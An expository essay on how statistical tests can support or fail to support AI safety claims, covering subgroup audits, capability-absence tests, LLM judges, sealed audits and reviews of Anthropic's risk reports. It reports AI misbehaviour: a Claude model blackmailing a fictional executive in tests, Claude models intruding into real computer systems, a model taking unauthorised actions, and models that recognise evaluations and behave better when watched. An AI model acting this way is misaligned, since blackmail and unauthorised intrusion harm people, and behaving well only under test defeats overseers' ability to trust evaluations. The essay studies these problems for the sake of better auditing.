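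The two hypotheses cannot both be true, since an auditor cannot settle on failing groups if there are none. The auditor can therefore test both at once, each at the 5% level, and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting either. But both can be false, because a system may have a failing group that this auditor would never find.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap closes as the budget grows if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that it always ends up on failing groups when any exist. The proof shows both that a failing group exists if the auditor settles on one, which is true whatever the auditor's skill, and that a consistent auditor eventually settles on a failing group if one exists. A developer needs the second result, which depends on the quality of the auditor, to turn a pass into a claim that the system has no failing group.

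Many strategies qualify, such as sampling at random while learning to predict which inputs the system gets wrong. But the theorem concerns what happens in the limit, and the experiments are limited to 40 cases. A strategy that is guaranteed to find every failing group eventually may still have little chance of finding one in 40 tries.

Another theorem shows why the auditor has to spend the whole budget before passing a system. The argument compares two possible audits. In the first, the auditor never settles on a failing group, so the system should pass. The second is identical until just before the budget runs out, when the auditor discovers a failing group and stays with it, so the auditor's null is true. Until that discovery, the results have the same probabilities in both audits, so a test would pass the system early equally often in each. An early pass is an error in the second audit,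 so a test that limits such errors to 5% can pass the system early at most 5% of the time in the first, which a test that ignored the results could also do.

The test of the auditor's null therefore starts when the budget ends, and its ratio grows with each right answer. At a threshold of 85%, even an auditor who bets on perfect accuracy needs 19 right answers in a row for the ratio to reach 20, and one who bets on 95% needs 27. With a bare likelihood ratio, the developer could have counted right answers from the first case, including those from groups the auditor tried only while learning where to look.

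### Weak auditors and strong ones

The main experiment uses GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues assigned each type of question a probability of a right answer and used it to simulate results, without running any AI system. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in simulated systems with a severe flaw, 50% to 75% with a medium flaw and 60% to 77% with a small one. Accuracy in the other subjects was 85% or above. For each setting, they ran 100 simulated audits of up to 250 cases.

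An auditor who already knew where the flaw was needed as few as 15 to 25 cases to reject the claim. This fits a rough calculation that, at a true accuracy of 65%, an auditor who bets on 65% multiplies the money by 20 in about 25 cases on average. An auditor who had to learn where the flaw was by training small neural networks on the marks so far did worse, but much better than auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. The version that both estimated the accuracy and spread its bets over starting times found flaws most often. Spreading the bets made little difference when the auditor fixed the accuracy beforehand.

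When the system had no flaw, every method usually passed it and none reported a failing group. The better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept finding the hardest questions, which the system answered correctly less often. Results were similar with budgets of 10 and 70 cases.

Worryingly, the auditors with fixed plans often passed flawed systems. These passes do not count as errors, because such an auditor would not have settled on the failing group. So a developer could hire a weak auditor and truthfully report a pass from a test with a 5% error rate. Zhou and colleagues warn against reading such a pass as evidence that the system is robust. The severity of a pass depends on the auditor's chance of catching a flaw. The experimenters estimated this chance in simulations, for flaws they had planted. An auditor could publish similar estimates before auditing a real system, and these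 would be more informative about a pass than the 5% error rate.

Chemistry supplies 187 of the 448 questions, so the planted flaw was much easier to find than one in a group near the 5% minimum would have been. The other main experiment was more realistic. It tested a language-model system that extracts 28 categories of information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes, such as housing, substance use and family contacts. Human experts had annotated 81 notes for every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts in 88% of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use.

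The system scored below the 83% threshold in 11 of the 28 categories. Over 40 repeated audits, the learning auditor with spread bets again did best, apart from an auditor told in advance about a weak category. The learning auditor received only the text of the notes and the category definitions, but still learned to concentrate on the categories where the system did badly.

A likelihood ratio on the overall results would have missed all this. If the comparisons were independent, the data would favour an accuracy of 88% over 83% by a factor of about four billion. That is strong evidence about average accuracy, but the claim was about every group.

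Applying the method to a language model in open-ended use is harder. The auditor often has no pool of real inputs and has to write test cases or generate them with another model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor then cannot be sure that a failing group makes up 5% of real use. A rejection shows that the system fails on some kind of input, but that kind may be too rare to contradict the claim. A pass applies only to the mix of inputs the auditor tested.

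Sequential audits can also end with no verdict. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether gateways, services that pass users' requests on to AI models, secretly send some requests to a different model from the one they advertise. With 30% of the traffic diverted, an e-process at the 5% level needed an average of about 28 queries to catch a substitute of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to catch an unrelated model. It caught both more than 99% of the time. When only a setting that controls the randomness of answers differed, it reached a verdict in under 1% of runs of 200 queries. The paper rightly classes such audits as indeterminate rather than clean.

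### Showing that a capability is absent

Before releasing a model, developers often test whether it can do something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and report that it could not. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post about reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. A model that completes a task can do it, but concluding from a run without successes that a model can't do the task requires a statistical argument.

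In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi take as their null hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, so the developer has to show that it is lower. They derive exact tests that hold for small numbers of trials, and curves showing how likely a harmless model is to pass. The table gives the number of trials that such a test requires at the 5% level.

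| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If a model's true rate is a tenth of the threshold, the version that allows one success raises its chance of passing from about 74% to about 92%. Fifty attempts without a success rule out only rates of about 5.8% or more. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

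With a likelihood ratio, a developer could again choose a convenient rival rate. The same fifty attempts favour a rate of zero over a rate of 10% by a factor of 194, but over a rate of 1% by a factor of only 1.7. The test's threshold has to be the rate that matters for policy.

Their sequential version, based on Wald's test, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For example, if the threshold is 1%, both error rates are set at 5%, and the auditor wants to clear a model with a success rate of 0.1%, a fixed test needs 628 trials and allows two successes. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 390 trials on average for such a model, or 37% fewer. The saving matters if each trial takes an expert hours to grade.

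Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give corrections for testing several capabilities at once, using Bonferroni's method and Simes's less strict one. Whether a developer needs them depends on the claim. If the developer tests ten capabilities and lists the ones that are absent, each test adds a chance of listing one wrongly. Bonferroni's correction then requires 528 trials without a success, instead of 299, to rule out a success rate of 1% for each of the ten.

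If the developer instead claims that all ten are absent, and does so only when all ten tests succeed, no correction is necessary. For the developer to make this claim when a capability is present, the test for that capability would have to go wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. An auditor searching for a failure does need a correction, because any one of the tests can refute the claim by chance.

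The test bounds the model's success rate with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) emphasises that a demonstrated capability is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that a model may do much better in real use than in a controlled evaluation. So a developer who has ruled out a success rate of 1% has ruled it out only for the set-up tested. The success rate of a user with better prompts is effectively a different hypothesis, and more trials in the original set-up do not test it.

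### When another model marks the answers

All these tests assume that someone knows which answers were failures. Developers increasingly leave the marking to another language model, known as a judge, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 200 will flag five answers in 1,000, on average, from a system that never fails. Those five flags would look the same as result A (five failures in 1,000 trials), and the ratio of 58 against the developer's limit would reflect only the judge's errors. A judge can also miss failures, which makes the system look safer than it is. If it misses half of them, 1,000 trials with no flags provide only about as much evidence of safety as 500 correctly marked trials with no failures.

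*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that accounts for the judge's mistakes. The null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above a limit, so the developer must show that the rate is below the limit. People and the judge both mark the same small set of answers, typically 100, to estimate how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. The judge then marks a large set alone, typically 10,000 answers.

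If the limit on the failure rate is 25%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers would flag 30% of all answers from a system exactly at the limit (90% of the failing quarter plus 10% of the rest). The test sets its threshold below 30% to allow for chance, mostly because 100 human-marked answers give only a rough estimate of the judge's error rates. If 25 of those 100 answers were failures, the threshold falls to about 25%, which is the share the judge would flag if the true failure rate were about 19%.

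With the 100 human marks alone, the developer would need an observed failure rate below about 18%, so the 10,000 extra marks have moved the threshold by only one percentage point. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be about 24%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and attribute it to having to estimate how good the judge is. More human marks narrow the gap, as does reliable prior knowledge of the judge's abilities, although the test can clear too many unsafe systems if that knowledge is wrong.

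Feng and colleagues simulated 1,000 audits for each setting, and also used public data labelled by people to test small toxicity classifiers and the safety of a chat model's responses. The test kept wrong certifications to about 5% or less, even with judges that flagged half or more of the good answers. With such judges, though, the test was worse than using the 100 human marks alone, or at best no better. A judge is also less useful for very safe systems, because more of its flags are false alarms. Prediction-powered inference, another family of methods, uses the judge's marks to make an estimate from human marks more precise, and it usually cleared more of the safe systems than the test did. Feng and colleagues accept this loss because their test shows the auditor what is wrong with the judge.

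The guarantee is weaker than that of an e-value. The theorem limits the probability of wrongly certifying a system to 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, so the probability can exceed 5% at a given sample size. In one of the paper's examples, a hate-speech classifier was wrong 41% of the time, the limit was 30%, and people had marked only 25 answers. The judge caught every mistake among those 25 but also flagged 9 of the 17 correct answers, which suggested that it was very prone to false alarms. The test therefore raised its threshold for the share of answers flagged to 67%, before allowing for chance. The judge flagged only 44.7% of the large set, so the test certified a classifier that should have failed.

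In another set of 25, the classifier happened to make only three mistakes. An auditor using the human marks alone would have certified it, but the judge's marks correctly prevented this. Both errors came from the small human sample. Repeating the judge's part of the first audit would not have helped, because with thousands of marks the judge would have flagged about 45% every time. The 5% is an average over the human samples that the auditor might have drawn. Someone who reuses one unlucky sample to audit many systems could make the same mistake on all of them.

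The method stops being useful when failures are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and the developer's limit is a 0.1% failure rate. The judge would flag about 1.09% of the answers from a system at the limit and 1% from a system that never fails. To tell the two apart, the auditor must know the judge's false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. That takes more than 30,000 human-marked answers, even to give a system that never fails an even chance of passing. Without a judge, people could clear the same system by reading 2,995 of its answers and finding no failures.

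## Which safety claims do such tests leave unsettled?

A system with a failure rate at the developer's limit of 0.1% will fail five or more times in 1,000 trials in only 0.36% of audits. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, the test inputs resemble real use, the grading is sound and the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A test therefore checks the claim together with these assumptions, and a bad result shows only that the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in his field in 1906.

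### How a little doubt shrinks the evidence

Result A (five failures in 1,000 trials) favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 0.1% by a factor of 58 if the grading is sound. If the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 250, the ratio averaged over the sound and the faulty grader falls to about 8. This is because the faulty grader would flag about 0.5% of answers from a system at the developer's limit of 0.1%, which is about five in 1,000 trials. If the grader keeps flagging one answer in 200, more trials raise the ratio only to about 9.

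Whether people then blame the claim or the grader depends on their prior beliefs. An auditor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be 89% sure after result A that the rate is 0.5%. A developer who was initially 99% sure of the 0.1% rate would still be 92% sure of it, and would conclude that the grader was faulty. Both have reasoned correctly, and testing the grader separately would settle their disagreement.

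A good result can depend on an assumption in the same way. Result B (no failures) favours 0.1% over 0.5% by a factor of 55. If there is a 10% chance that the system recognises tests and never fails in them, the factor falls to about 4. More trials then weaken the evidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the factor is only about 1.4, because at either rate that many trials without a failure probably means that the system recognises the tests.

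Tests with controlled error rates are just as vulnerable to a wrong model of the data. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* shows that when none of the hypotheses describes how the data arose, the true probability of a type I error can grow with the sample size and approach 1. If a system fails at exactly the permitted rate of 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, an ordinary test at the 5% level rejects the developer's true claim in about 14% of audits with 1,000 trials and about 84% of audits with 10,000.

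The same paper finds that comparing two fixed hypotheses by their likelihoods is safer, because the comparison increasingly tends to pick the hypothesis closer to the process that produced the data. This holds in the example, where a flag rate of 0.2% is closer to 0.1% than to 0.5%. But the process that produced the data includes the grader. If the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 250, the flag rate is closer to 0.5%, and more trials make the auditor more certain of the wrong rate.

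### Systems that recognise the audit

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates how much recognition can matter. The safety claim is that a system fails on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the audit certifies it if it fails at most 11 of 400. A system at exactly 5% would pass at most 2.5% of the time. deVadoss then assumes that the system recognises some share of the audit's inputs and fails 60% less often on those. The table shows the chance that the audit certifies a system that breaks the limit.

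| True failure rate | Recognises no audit inputs | Recognises half | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Suppose a system fails 6% of the time in use, but recognises every audit input and fails 60% less often in the audit, or 2.4% of the time. It then averages about 10 failures in 400 audit inputs instead of 24, so it usually passes. The statistics correctly describe its behaviour in audits, but they leave its failure rate in use unsettled. These calculations did not involve a language model, and the 60% reduction is an assumption. The real figure for any given system is unknown.

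deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit, which works as follows.

1. Before the system starts work, the auditor picks at random which of its coming real tasks to grade.
2. The auditor publishes an encrypted form of the list. Nobody can read it yet, and the auditor cannot change it later.
3. The system does its work.
4. The auditor reveals the list and grades those tasks.

The system cannot tell which tasks count towards the audit, so it can only do well in the audit by doing well in general. The chance of certifying a system with a 6% failure rate is then 0.2%, however good the system is at recognising ordinary tests. The grader must be independent of the developer, and the system must not be able to observe the grading.

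A sealed audit also counts failures only after they have happened to real users. That is acceptable when testing a claim about wrong answers in a customer-service system, but not when testing a claim that a model will not help someone make a biological weapon.

Drawing the tasks from real use also addresses the assumption that test inputs resemble it. In an ordinary audit, the developer may tell the auditor what real use looks like. deVadoss simulated 500 systems, each with eight kinds of task and a different failure rate on each. When the developer could describe the mix of tasks freely, it nearly always exaggerated the share of easy ones. This raised the average chance of certification from 0.2% to 46% among the 421 systems whose true failure rates exceeded the 5% limit. A large enough penalty for descriptions that didn't match real use brought the chance back to about 0.2%, although no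 finite penalty makes exact honesty the developer's best policy in every case.

A certificate also covers only the version tested. Developers change their systems often, and each new audit is another chance to pass by luck. In a simulation of 24 successive audits, each at the 5% level, 23% of sequences included at least one certificate for a version that was exactly at the limit and should have failed. Halving the permitted error rate with each audit cut this share to 1%, but the audits then certified only 21% of the acceptable versions.

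Models may also have been exposed to a published test before they take it. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 test runs, while several later Claude models never did so in the same test. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, but Anthropic cautioned that earlier knowledge of the test might have influenced the results.

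### Two verdicts from the same transcripts

In *Noisy but Valid*, human marks are the standard that a judge model must match. But people may not agree on what counts as some kinds of failure. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) audited three models for deception in conversation. They ran 120 six-turn conversations with each model and had the same three models mark the transcripts against a detailed written rubric. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge found free of deception.

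| Model audited | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

Suppose GPT-5.5's developer claims that at most 10% of such conversations are deceptive. Opus marks about 24 of the 120 as deceptive, so a test rejects the claim with a p-value of about 0.08%. Grok marks about six, so a test of the opposite claim, that more than 10% are deceptive, rejects it at the 5% level. Both tests use the same transcripts and control their error rates.

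Random variation in the marking does not explain the disagreement between markers. When Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 mark the same transcripts five more times, its figure for GPT-5.5 stayed between 81% and 83%. GPT-5.5 and Opus gave figures only two points apart for GPT-5.5's conversations, but they agreed on just 10 of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged. Opus more often flagged mild concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual lapses. They seem to apply different definitions of deception, and more transcripts won't settle which definition is right. Someone has to decide what the claim means before a test can bear on it.

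### Errors in the audit's own code

Even with an agreed definition, an audit's conclusion can result from an error in the software that runs it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, looked for such errors in their own work, which checked safety benchmarks by editing the questions. A model's score should stay the same when a question is reworded and should normally change when its meaning changes. They ran five benchmarks on two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and found five kinds of failure.

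| Failure | Example from the self-audit |
|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the model | On two benchmarks, relabelling the answer options changed nothing in the text that the program scored |
| The program misreads answers | It could read only 44% of Qwen's answers on one benchmark, and marked the rest wrong |
| The scoring breaks the benchmark's rules | Mistral scored 99% on a test of stereotyping because the program counted the stereotypical sentence as correct |
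| The error margins ignore pairing | The program treated a question and its edited version as unrelated, which distorted the margins |
| The metric suits a different kind of benchmark | A score that did not move could mean a broken benchmark or a perfectly fair model |

The stereotyping result is the most alarming for anyone who relies on audits, because a reader would have taken 99% as excellent evidence of fairness when the model was choosing the stereotype almost every time. The edits that never reached the model are worse in one way. If the model sees the same question twice, its score cannot change, so the audit will report a stable result whether or not the model is stable. Such a test has no severity. An auditor who knew this would assign the result the same probability under every hypothesis, so every likelihood ratio would be 1.

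Li and colleagues introduced one of the errors themselves while fixing another, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw scores. They now propose six checks that a result must pass before it counts as confirmatory. Of their ten results, three were ineligible, three relied on scoring methods that they had not validated, two failed numerical checks and two were exploratory. None could have been confirmatory, because two of the six checks were still only proposals, so the lack of confirmatory results is not evidence against the benchmarks. One audit of ten results doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that careful people make them and that readers could not have found them from the published numbers.

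### Blaming the set-up

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. A search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three. That count depended on the set of transcripts being complete, but it was not, and the search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

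Such tests leave unsettled whether the incidents were evidence about the models or only about the configuration. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that a critic of Anthropic quoted a letter from the company to Congress, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from this claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

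Popper would accept the misconfiguration as an excuse only if it made the developer's position more testable, and it does. If the models misbehaved because they believed they were in a simulation, they should behave better when they know that the target is real. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, so the excuse looks weak, at least for that model.

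Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may have become better at spotting tests, and the count of attacks cannot show which.

### "The risk is low"

All the tests so far need a claim that gives the results a probability, or at least an upper limit on it. Claims about a model's dispositions often give neither. One example is the August rating of "low" for misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The absence of a catastrophe so far barely tests that rating. If one hypothesis puts the chance of a catastrophe in a given year at 1% and another puts it at 10%, a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely under the first as under the second.

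In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

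These two judgements are consistent under Royall's distinction between belief and evidence. The best guess is what the reviewers believe, given everything they know about such models. The criticism is about how much the report's evidence adds.

A likelihoodist can assess that evidence only by comparing rival hypotheses. Clean tests count heavily against the hypothesis that the model is misaligned and makes no effort to hide it. But a misaligned model that behaves well whenever it might be under test would produce clean tests about as often as an aligned model, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1. Like the trick deck, this hypothesis fits whatever the tests show. It is harder to dismiss because researchers have trained a version of Llama-3 to behave in just this way, and Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more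 often than Anthropic believes.

A Bayesian can assign a prior to a model that hides its misalignment, but also needs one for possibilities that nobody has listed. Suppose an auditor gives an 80% chance to an aligned model, 10% to an openly misaligned one, 5% to a misaligned one that hides it, and 5% to something nobody has described. The probability of clean test results is 90% if the model is aligned or hiding its misalignment, and 1% if it is openly misaligned. After clean results, the probability of open misalignment falls to about 0.1%. The combined probability of the hidden and undescribed cases, which started at 10%, is then between about 6% and 12%. The exact figure depends on how probable clean results are under the undescribed possibility, which cannot be calculated.

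One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument is that its list of threats is sufficient, which is in effect a prior. Another is that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, but their headings use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If each argument independently cut the odds of such misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But if all four assumed that a misaligned model would have revealed itself somewhere, they would do little to rule out a misaligned model that hadn't.

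Severe testing fits METR's criticism best. Mayo's second condition is that the test would very probably have gone worse for the claim if the claim were false, and one can judge this without a statistical model. Jurkovic and colleagues in effect applied this condition and were not confident that it was met. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their own review was not a severe test by this standard either. They called it relatively lightweight and relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could find gaps in the argument but had little chance of finding facts that the report left out.

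When severity is judged informally, reasonable people can disagree about what a set of tests would have caught and have no calculation to settle it. But judging severity this way still helps identify which tests matter most to the argument. If the case for low risk rests mostly on what the models cannot do, the capability tests need to be severe, and the alignment tests matter less.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that Anthropic's tests might not have exposed misaligned reasoning in Claude Opus 4, but still agreed that the risk was low, citing limited capabilities and experience with past models. The first of these reasons holds only while capabilities stay limited. In November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this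 time from models that automate AI research, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A claim about such a threshold is easier to dispute than a rating of "low", because the developer has said beforehand what would count as crossing it.

Auditors could also measure how well they find misalignment, much as Zhou and colleagues did with planted flaws, if a developer gave them models deliberately trained to misbehave in secret. If auditors who did not know which models had been trained this way caught all 20 of them, they could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of such models. This is a claim about a rate, so any of the tests with controlled error rates can handle it. The result would carry over to a real model only if accidental misalignment is about as easy to find as planted misalignment.
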